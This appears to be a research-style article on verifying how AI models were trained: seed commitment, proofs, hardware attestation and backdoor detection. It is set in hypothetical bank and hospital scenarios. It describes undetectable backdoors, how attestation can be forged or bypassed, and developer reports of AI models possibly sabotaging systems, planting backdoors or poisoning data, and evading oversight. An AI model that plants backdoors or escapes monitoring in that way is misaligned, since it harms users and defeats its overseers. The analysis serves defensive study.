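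zkLLMPoT's figure of 13 billion weights is for proving a finished model's test score. The method doesn't prove any training steps, despite a name that ends in "proof of training". The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. Committing first prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. Liang and colleagues calculated the times by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic numbers, and the proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. They caution that such a certificate isn't a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

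This would give the bank a more trustworthy version of its held-out test, but it would miss Snoogle's backdoor for the same reason the held-out test does. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes another approach, in which a verifier with little computing power tests whether a model's error is close to the lowest possible. That approach would also miss the backdoor for this reason.

Proving a fine-tuning run is more realistic, because an adapter changes few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving one step takes about 17 seconds for an adapter of rank 8 and 31 seconds for one of rank 16. A fine-tune of 10,000 steps at rank 8 would take about 47 hours to prove. The proof for the whole run is about four megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.2 seconds. If the base model has not been tampered with, a proof like this could show that an adapter came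 only from the declared data.

### A backdoor that alters no step

All these methods check whether each set of weights follows from the one before, so they can't catch the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, which is already in the starting weights. Because *k* is 0 in the sampling formula, the bank has no chance of catching Snoogle, no matter how many steps it checks.

Jia and colleagues' verifier checks each layer's starting weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures whether a set of numbers fits a claimed distribution. The test is good at detecting a partly trained starting model, because as few as one to seven training steps were enough to make the weights fail. But if lattice problems are hard, Snoogle's vectors pass this and every other efficient statistical test.

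Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to make sure that the random numbers are honest.

The bank, as verifier, can supply the random numbers for the training run by sending Snoogle a short random seed, which a standard public generator expands into all the numbers the run needs. This works well when only the bank will use the model. If many people will rely on it, they would have to trust whoever chose the numbers, since that party could plant the backdoor instead.

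The trainer can prove that it drew the numbers properly. Goldwasser and colleagues don't say how, but Choi and colleagues describe a method that would serve. The trainer must compute the seed from the data:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ *H*(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r*).

Here *H* is a public hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer may choose in order to run several experiments. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier recomputes the seed and generates the same weights from it. Choi and colleagues designed this method to stop forged transcripts, and it would also block the cosine attack, because Snoogle could no longer pick a key and then draw vectors to fit it.

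Snoogle could still try all of the roughly four billion values of *r*. Suppose each hidden unit's vector had a one-in-ten chance of fitting a key that Snoogle had chosen in advance. In a network with 100 hidden units, they would all fit with probability 10^−100, so four billion attempts would almost certainly fail. Fixing the order of the data also matters, because a trainer who can choose the order can steer a model by rearranging clean examples, and every step would still reproduce.

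The last option is for several parties to generate the numbers jointly, with a coin-flipping protocol. The bank and Snoogle each choose a long random string and publish a hash of it. Once both hashes are published, they reveal the strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the bank's string began 1011 and Snoogle's began 0110, the result would begin 1101. The hashes prevent either party from changing its string after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one of them chose honestly. With more parties, one honest participant is still enough. The party that reveals last can see the result first and may refuse to continue if it doesn't like it, so the others must treat a refusal as a failed check rather than start again.

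Whichever method they use, Snoogle has to commit to the code before it learns the seed, and the seed has to feed a generator that the bank recognises. If Snoogle could supply its own generator, it could hide the key there and accept any seed the bank chose. For regulators who want to check large training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) similarly recommends a known generator and a short seed for the starting weights.

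### When the trainer also writes the recipe

Goldwasser and colleagues say that verified training protects a customer only if the provider supplies nothing but computing power. The customer has to specify the model, the data, the code and the source of the random numbers. They consider it much harder to protect a customer who also relies on the provider's expertise, and leave that problem open.

A company that rents a cluster can check a training run more easily, because it wrote the recipe. The same checks would help a developer that suspects one of its own engineers. If the engineer secretly changed the code or a library on the training machines, as Tian allegedly did at ByteDance, a colleague who repeated the steps with the approved versions would get different weights.

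The bank doesn't know how to train a classifier, so it hired Snoogle, which could propose a recipe that includes a few hundred mislabelled applications in the data or a signature check in the model code. The bank could then verify every step and every random number and still receive the backdoored model that the recipe describes. To rule that out, someone independent has to judge the recipe. A careful expert could read the code, but checking the data is harder. Olmo 3's developers published their data, for example, but an outsider looking for 250 poisoned documents would have to search through billions.

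## Hardware attestation of training

Re-running training steps takes extra computation, and proving that they were done correctly takes an enormous amount. Another option is to train on chips that sign a record of the software they load, so that others can check remotely what ran.

### What the chip signs

Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA give each processor a secret signing key that software can't read, and they vouch for the matching public key. When the processor starts a program in protected mode, it first computes a hash of the program, called a measurement. It can then sign the measurement and send it to anyone who asks. This exchange is called remote attestation.

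The protected program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that other software can't read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys the machine's operating system never has, and detects attempts to alter that memory. Recent processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers can run ordinary training software in it without rewriting it.

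### One training job

Suppose the bank decides to do without Snoogle. It writes its own training program and rents a machine from a cloud provider it doesn't fully trust. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that attests training on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. With a system like theirs, the job would go as follows:

1. The bank packs the training program and its libraries into one image, asks a second expert to review it, and records its hash. It also records a hash of its past applications.
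2. The bank sends the provider the image and a random number, called a challenge. The Intel processor measures the image before running it.
3. The virtual machine gets a signed report from the graphics processor about its firmware and settings. The two chips agree on a secret key and encrypt what they send each other, because the provider controls the wires between them.
4. The program trains the classifier. It hashes the applications it reads, the settings and the finished weights.
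5. The program gives these hashes and the challenge to the Intel processor, which adds the measurement from step 2. A protected Intel program then signs the whole report in a form that outsiders can verify.
6. The bank checks the signatures and the challenge, and compares the hashes with its own records.

The challenge shows that the report is new, because nobody could have signed it before the bank chose the number. The bank also needs the measurement, because the chip signs whatever hashes the program supplies. The provider could load a different program that supplied the hash of the bank's data while training on something else. That program would have a different measurement, so the bank would reject the report.

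The data need extra care because a large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory. The provider's disk holds it, and the provider could supply the real data while the program computed the hash and poisoned data during training. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each record at the moment the program reads it for training. They multiply the results:

*M* = ∏ *H*(*d*ᵢ ‖ *i*) mod *q*,

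where *d*ᵢ is record number *i*, *H* is a hash function whose output is treated as a number, and *q* is a fixed 2,048-bit prime. Training programs usually read records in random order, which doesn't affect a product. But if the program asks for record 3 and the provider supplies record 8, the product includes *H*(*d*₈ ‖ 3) and no longer matches. The system can also attest that *M* and an ordinary hash came from the same dataset, so the bank can compare *M* with a hash it published earlier.

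An attestation report like this can also rule out the cosine backdoor, as long as the image contains a standard generator and the seed comes from one of the methods in the previous section. The provider then can't substitute its own random numbers without changing a hash.

### Attesting a whole pipeline

A language model usually goes through several training stages, often on different machines. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links these stages together. At each stage, software hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a record with a key from the trusted execution environment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, and a public log stores all the records. A verifier can trace the released model back to the data. If someone altered a checkpoint between two stages, the output hash of the first stage wouldn't match the input hash of the second.

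Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two kinds of small language model, and training took less than 8% longer. However, Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas doesn't cover computation on graphics processors, which do nearly all the work in large training runs. It also hashes whole files, so a provider could change a file between hashing and training.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes work on commercial versions at EQTY Lab and at Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the processors sign a record of the first software loaded, and a temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor still needs detailed logs of all that software and data, because a list of hashes doesn't show what a program does.

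### What it costs on current processors

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for this kind of protection, known as confidential computing, on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin processors. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the direct links between H100s, which are Hopper processors, had no encryption, so secure traffic had to go through the host machine. NVIDIA later added a mode that assigns all eight processors in a machine, and the switches between them, to one protected virtual machine. Blackwell processors can encrypt the direct links.

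*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, says that Google's own AI chips didn't yet support confidential computing. It also says that Anthropic trains and runs models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. A developer that trains on several kinds of chip might be able to attest only part of a run.

The measured slowdowns for training differ enormously.

| Study | Training job | Effect of confidential mode |
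|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic, eight B200s | 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | About 43 billion weights, only some used for each token, eight B200s | 11% longer |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of several models, four processors, default settings | 8.7 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, four processors, default settings | 41.6 times as long |
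| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, four processors, tuned settings | 3 times as long |

The calculations hardly slow down. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data. After each training step, the processors combine their results, and each one encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, explain that the number of exchanges grows with the number of processors. By default, their software also split the results into many small packets. Sending fewer, larger packets removed most of the delay.

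The two studies used different software and divided the work differently, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from newer chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits if the slowdown looks small, but they compared both modes on the same machine. With their 10–13% slowdown, Olmo 3's 44 days of pretraining would take four to six days longer.

That estimate assumes the slowdown stays the same across many machines, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. Olmo 3 used up to 1,024 graphics processors, with eight in each of 128 machines. On the system Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a graphics processor's memory and the network, so data has to pass through the machine's main processor. Yin and Wang measured that route on a B300, where one program could send 55 gigabytes a second to the graphics processor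 normally but only 11 in confidential mode. Two graphics processors in the same protected virtual machine exchanged 510 gigabytes a second over their direct link.

A verifier also needs evidence about every device. On the B300 machines, the provider runs the software that divides the processors among customers and programs the switches between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can't get signed evidence about that software or the routes it sets. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but 1,024 GPUs would need 15 racks. The programme for an NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) mentions a solution for several machines and calls it a challenge to attest dozens of devices as one system. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. The largest model they trained from scratch had 124 million weights, and they trained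 it on a single H100.

Hashing the data adds a smaller slowdown. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that their system slowed GPT-2 training by 5.6% when the data stayed on disk, in addition to any slowdown from confidential mode. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record for every model, so the percentage slowdown shrinks as the computation per record grows. Fine-tuning models with about four to eight billion weights took at most 2.3% longer.

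### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could read protected data from the memory of recent Intel and AMD machines. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors, which relies on the main processor. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company doesn't plan a fix. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a different physical attack that was also outside its threat model.

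Attackers can exploit some flaws without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found a way for a malicious cloud host to change the protected memory of virtual machines on AMD processors and forge attestation reports. Software updates can repair some flaws. After AMD fixed an earlier flaw that a local administrator could exploit, its attestation reports showed whether a machine had the fix, so a verifier could refuse machines without it. This check fails if an attacker can forge the report.

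*OVIG* (2026), a paper on another way to check outsourced training, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

### Who it stops

Attestation protects the bank well against a rogue administrator at the cloud provider who has only remote access. The administrator can't read or change the protected memory unless the hardware has a flaw, and can't start a different program without changing the measurement. Attestation protects the bank less well against the provider itself, which can attach devices to its servers. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of physical attack from the threats their hardware is meant to stop. A bank that distrusts the provider as a whole, or a government with power over it, would also need independent people to guard or inspect the machines.

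An intruder working over a network is in a similar position to the remote administrator. A verifier that compared measurements would have rejected the software image that OpenAI's agents substituted in July 2026. But the measurement describes the program as it started, so it stays the same if an intruder exploits a bug in the approved program to take control while it runs.

Attestation constrains an insider only if other people reviewed the approved code. A measurement that covered PyTorch would have exposed the ByteDance intern's alleged change to that library the next time the system started. But an engineer who adds the same change to the image before approval gets a valid report for the sabotaged version. An executive who decides which measurements count as approved can get one too, without deceiving anyone. Attestation also fails to detect data poisoned before the bank records its hash.

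If the bank hires Snoogle, it may receive a valid report about a program it isn't allowed to read. The bank can't learn what a secret program does from its hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a trusted authority to supply reference values for comparison. An independent reviewer could fill this role by reading Snoogle's code and data in private and publishing the hashes of what passed. The bank would then have to trust the reviewer's ability to spot a backdoor in the code or data.

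The chip maker is the one party that attestation can't constrain. It vouches for the keys, so it could help someone sign a false report, by choice or under government order. It could also build a backdoor into the chip. A customer who uses an Intel processor with an NVIDIA one has to trust both companies. Outsiders can't easily check the designs either. The stated aim of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, was to explain how the system works so that other researchers could examine it. Still, a chip maker would risk much more than Snoogle if it were caught signing false reports, because it could lose business with every customer.

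### Compared with re-running and proving

| Method | Extra cost | What the verifier relies on | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample of steps | About 5% of the original compute for a 99% chance of catching 100 altered steps in 100,000 | Its own machines and a complete transcript | During the run or later |
| Cryptographic proof of every step | About 15 minutes a step for a network with 10 million weights | Cryptographic assumptions and correct proof software | During the run or later, if the developer kept the records |
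| Attestation | 10–13% more time with 16-bit arithmetic on one eight-processor machine, plus hashing | The chip makers and physical security | Only during the run |

Attestation is the most practical of these methods when the bank needs every step covered and can accept its assumptions. Unlike re-running, it needs no tolerance for rounding, because the verifier doesn't repeat any arithmetic. But nobody can attest a model that has already finished training on ordinary machines, whereas a developer who kept a full transcript could still let someone re-run parts of it years later. Old attestation reports could become unreliable if someone stole a chip's key, because the thief could forge backdated reports. A public log that recorded the real reports before the theft would help to distinguish them from forgeries.

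A verifier can combine these methods to avoid some of their drawbacks. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) pairs a protected main processor with ordinary graphics processors, which don't need a confidential mode. The main processor keeps and updates the official copy of the weights, while the graphics processors do most of the calculations. The main processor repeats some of those calculations and stops the run if the results differ by more than a tolerance, but it is so much slower that it can check only occasionally. A hostile host could also keep its changes within the tolerance, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

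*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to verify training without trusting hardware. The trainer records quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during the run, and the verifier occasionally demands a replay of part of it. The paper reports little extra work for the trainer in tests on language models with 100 million to two billion weights, the largest about a sixteenth the size of Olmo 3.

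## Which assurances hold against which adversary

Signatures, repeated training steps, proofs and attestation reports each support an assurance that a supplier could give. The table lists six such assurances, from the weakest claim to the strongest, with the evidence a buyer should ask for and the adversaries each one protects against.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Holds against | Doesn't hold against |
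|---|---|---|---|
| These are the released bytes | A signature over every file, checked against the right signer when the model loads | Anyone who alters the files after signing | The publisher, anyone who tampered before signing, a thief with the signing key |
| This code and data produced them | Hashes of the code and data, plus repeated steps, a proof of training or an attestation report | A compute provider or engineer who departs from the approved recipe, within the limits of the method | Whoever wrote the recipe or supplied the data |
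| The trainer didn't choose the random numbers | A seed the trainer couldn't control, a standard generator, and evidence that the run used both | A trainer who hides a key in the starting weights | Anyone who puts a backdoor in the code or data |
| These named detectors found nothing | The detectors' versions and settings, the model's hash, and detection rates on known backdoors | Most attackers who reuse familiar methods | A trainer who adjusted the backdoor until the detectors missed it |
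| The error rate on this test distribution is at most *x* | A random, independently labelled sample that the trainer hasn't seen, and a model that stays fixed | Everyone, for inputs from that distribution | Anyone who sends other inputs, such as triggered ones |
| The model contains no backdoor | Good reason to believe that nobody who could have planted one did | Only the people whom that evidence rules out | Any other capable attacker |

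A supplier who establishes one claim hasn't necessarily established the ones above it. For example, the bank could measure a file's error rate even if nobody knew where the file came from. Proof that a random seed was drawn fairly is of little use without proof that the training run used it.

Some claims also go out of date. A clean scan means less once somebody publishes a way to evade the scanner, and an error rate may no longer apply when the bank attracts different customers.

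The error rate holds even if Snoogle wrote all the code and chose all the training data, but only for the test distribution. If a share *p* of the test inputs contain a trigger, the expected error rate is

(1 − *p*)*e*₀ + *pe*₁,

where *e*₀ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and *e*₁ is the rate on triggered ones. If *p* is one in a billion, even a backdoor that works every time adds at most a billionth to the total. Among the applications that Snoogle alters for its customers, however, *p* is 1.

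### Why inspection can't certify that a model is clean

Suppose the bank has an efficient test that passes 95% of honestly trained models. If a backdoor is undetectable, the test also passes almost exactly 95% of the models that contain it. A stricter test would reject honest and backdoored models at the same higher rate.

The bank therefore learns nothing from a pass. If 100 of 10,000 suppliers are hostile and use an undetectable backdoor, the test passes about 9,405 honest models and 95 backdoored ones. Backdoored models are 1% of those that pass, the same share as before the test. If the bank thought there was a 1% chance that Snoogle was hostile before the test, it should still think the chance is 1% after a pass.

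This argument is a theorem for any classifier behind an interface, and for the restricted kinds of network covered by the white-box proofs. Nobody has proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from every inspector who has its weights, so a reliable inspection method might exist, but nobody has found one. It would have to catch every backdoor that a capable trainer could devise, and published detectors miss some that researchers have built. Until someone finds such a method, an inspection does not give a supplier enough evidence to claim that a language model has no backdoor.

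Even a defender with unlimited computing power couldn't always detect a backdoor in networks with the compressing first layer that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa studied, because an honest trainer and a hostile one could produce exactly the same weights.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it, by querying the model on random inputs and combining the answers. The method works even on a malicious model, provided that the model is accurate on average and the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

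### If everyone was honest

Suppose the bank knows that everyone who contributed to the model was honest. The model then has no backdoor in the sense the proofs use, because nobody planted one. Training might still have accidentally produced a model that behaves badly under some rare condition, and the proofs about hostile trainers don't settle whether it did.

ARC notes that methods which push a model towards simpler or more general solutions might favour deceptive ones, because pursuing a goal can be a more general strategy than following a collection of separate habits. Retraining with such a method could therefore fail to remove a deceptive solution.

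Honest developers, however, have the training record. To study how much this helps, ARC suggests letting the defender in its game see the attacker's computations. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces such models and whether a training record would reveal them.

Knowing that a whole training process was free of tampering is harder than knowing that the developers were honest. Even if Olmo 3's developers are entirely trustworthy, a stranger whose web pages they trained on could have planted poisoned examples.

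### A hospital with four models to choose from

A hospital wants a classifier that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. Someone with a backdoor key could make it send a seriously ill patient to the back. The hospital has four candidates: a signed closed model, an open-weight model from a developer it distrusts, a stranger's fine-tune of a base model it trusts, and a model trained to the hospital's specification on rented machines.

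The buyer first runs each candidate model on 2,000 of its own recent scans, which no supplier has seen. If a model gets 100 of them wrong, its error rate on similar scans is probably between 4% and 6%, whoever trained it.

The closed model's vendor signs every release but runs the model on its own servers, so the hospital has no file to check. The signature helps the vendor notice if someone swaps the file. To benefit directly, the hospital would need an attestation report showing that the machine answering its requests had loaded the signed version. The vendor could still have planted a signature backdoor, and no efficient test through the interface would find it. The hospital can ask for a fixed version, an outside audit of the training and a contract that makes the vendor liable, but it still has to trust the vendor.

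The hospital can keep an exact copy of the open-weight model and run every published scanner on it. It can keep patients' data from the developer by using the model on a machine with no internet connection, and it can load the weights with a standard library instead of the developer's own code. But the developer it suspects chose the data, the code and the random numbers, and the hospital has no clean version for comparison. If none of the scanners finds a backdoor, the hospital has learned mainly that the developer wasn't careless.

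Because the hospital trusts the base model, it can subtract it from the stranger's fine-tune to see what changed. But teaching a general model to read X-rays probably changes it a great deal, and the hospital doesn't have the data that would explain those changes. It would do better to discard the fine-tune and fine-tune the base itself. This can be cheap, as Paxton-Fear's attack for under $100 showed, though the hospital would need enough labelled scans of its own.

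The hospital gets the most evidence when the provider trains the model to the hospital's specification. The hospital can record hashes of its code and data, draw the seed jointly with the provider, ask for an attestation report and repeat some steps elsewhere. This would protect it well against the provider's remote staff, but less well against someone who can attach equipment to the servers. The main remaining danger comes from people working for the hospital. An annotator could mislabel scans before the hospital hashes the data, or a consultant could write a malicious recipe. If nobody at the hospital can judge the consultant's work, the consultant is in Snoogle's position.

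For a hospital with some technical staff, the best choice is probably to combine the last two options. It could check the signature on the trusted base model, then fine-tune that model on its own scans, using rented machines that attest the run. It would then rely on the base model's developer, the chip makers and its own staff.

However, a loss of accuracy can outweigh better evidence about a model's origin. If the hospital's own model misread 8% of scans instead of 5%, it would make 1,500 more mistakes a year on 50,000 scans. That harm is nearly certain, while the backdoor may not exist. The hospital can also limit what a backdoor could do. If radiologists still read every scan and the model only sets the order, a trigger can delay a diagnosis but can't replace it. Taking images directly from the hospital's own scanners leaves outsiders few chances to add a trigger, but it wouldn't stop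 a backdoor that responds to something ordinary, such as a date or a make of scanner.

### How developers word their claims

The hospital may also want to read what large developers publish about their own risks. Some publish safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which describe its models and safeguards and estimate how likely the models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

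*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk from misaligned autonomous actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives nearly the same rating for sabotage, which it defines as an AI model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. Two of the eight routes it considers are backdoors in code and poisoned training data, which a model might plant to help its successors. The definition does not cover a human engineer who plants the same backdoor.

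The "very low" rating is hard to check by itself, but there are more detailed estimates behind it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described how Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk on each route and estimates their strength. An outsider can dispute one of those estimates more easily than the overall rating.

NDTV quotes Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch".

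Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, set aside most deliberate tampering. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its claim that risk from "engineered misalignment" is low and that the analysis can therefore be limited to misalignment that emerges naturally. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI causes on purpose, including by poisoning data. This is the case where the proofs about undetectable backdoors could apply.

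The two statements are compatible if the low estimate depends on keeping attackers out of the pipeline, or on few people wanting to attack it. They would conflict if the estimate depended on finding a backdoor in the finished model. Part of Anthropic's argument is that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. This seems right. For example, an executive could want a model to be secretly loyal to the company's leaders without wanting a disaster.

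Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in the August report. It repeats the new rating, "low rather than very low", in the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Those incidents involved the behaviour of models, so readers can learn little about human saboteurs from the change.

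A statement that monitoring found no sabotage means much less without details of how the monitoring was tested and how often it errs. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. According to thezvi, a later stage of Anthropic's monitoring reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real alarms.

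Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Such logs could help trace which code and data produced a model, provided insiders couldn't edit them.

OpenAI's published wording also mostly concerns what its models might do. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, for risks that come from evading oversight. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for work on its Astra models and kept many jobs paused until they met the standard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company said it was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather "more evidence of alignment".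 Stricter security would also hinder a human saboteur, but evidence that a model behaves well in tests doesn't show that nobody tampered with its training.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy behind Anthropic's risk reports, GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This reliance matters most for sabotage by insiders, because the insiders a report should cover may help write or approve it.

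A developer could make the narrower claim, which outsiders could check, that nobody can change a model's training code, data or weights without a second person's approval and a log entry that neither person can alter. Suppose 500 people have access and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of attempting sabotage in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 1%. If reviewers catch nine attempts in ten, the chance that one succeeds is about 0.1%.

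These numbers are invented, but a developer could publish how many people have access and let an auditor submit harmless test changes to measure how many the reviewers catch. The developer should also name any executive who can waive the second approval, because the claim wouldn't hold against that person.
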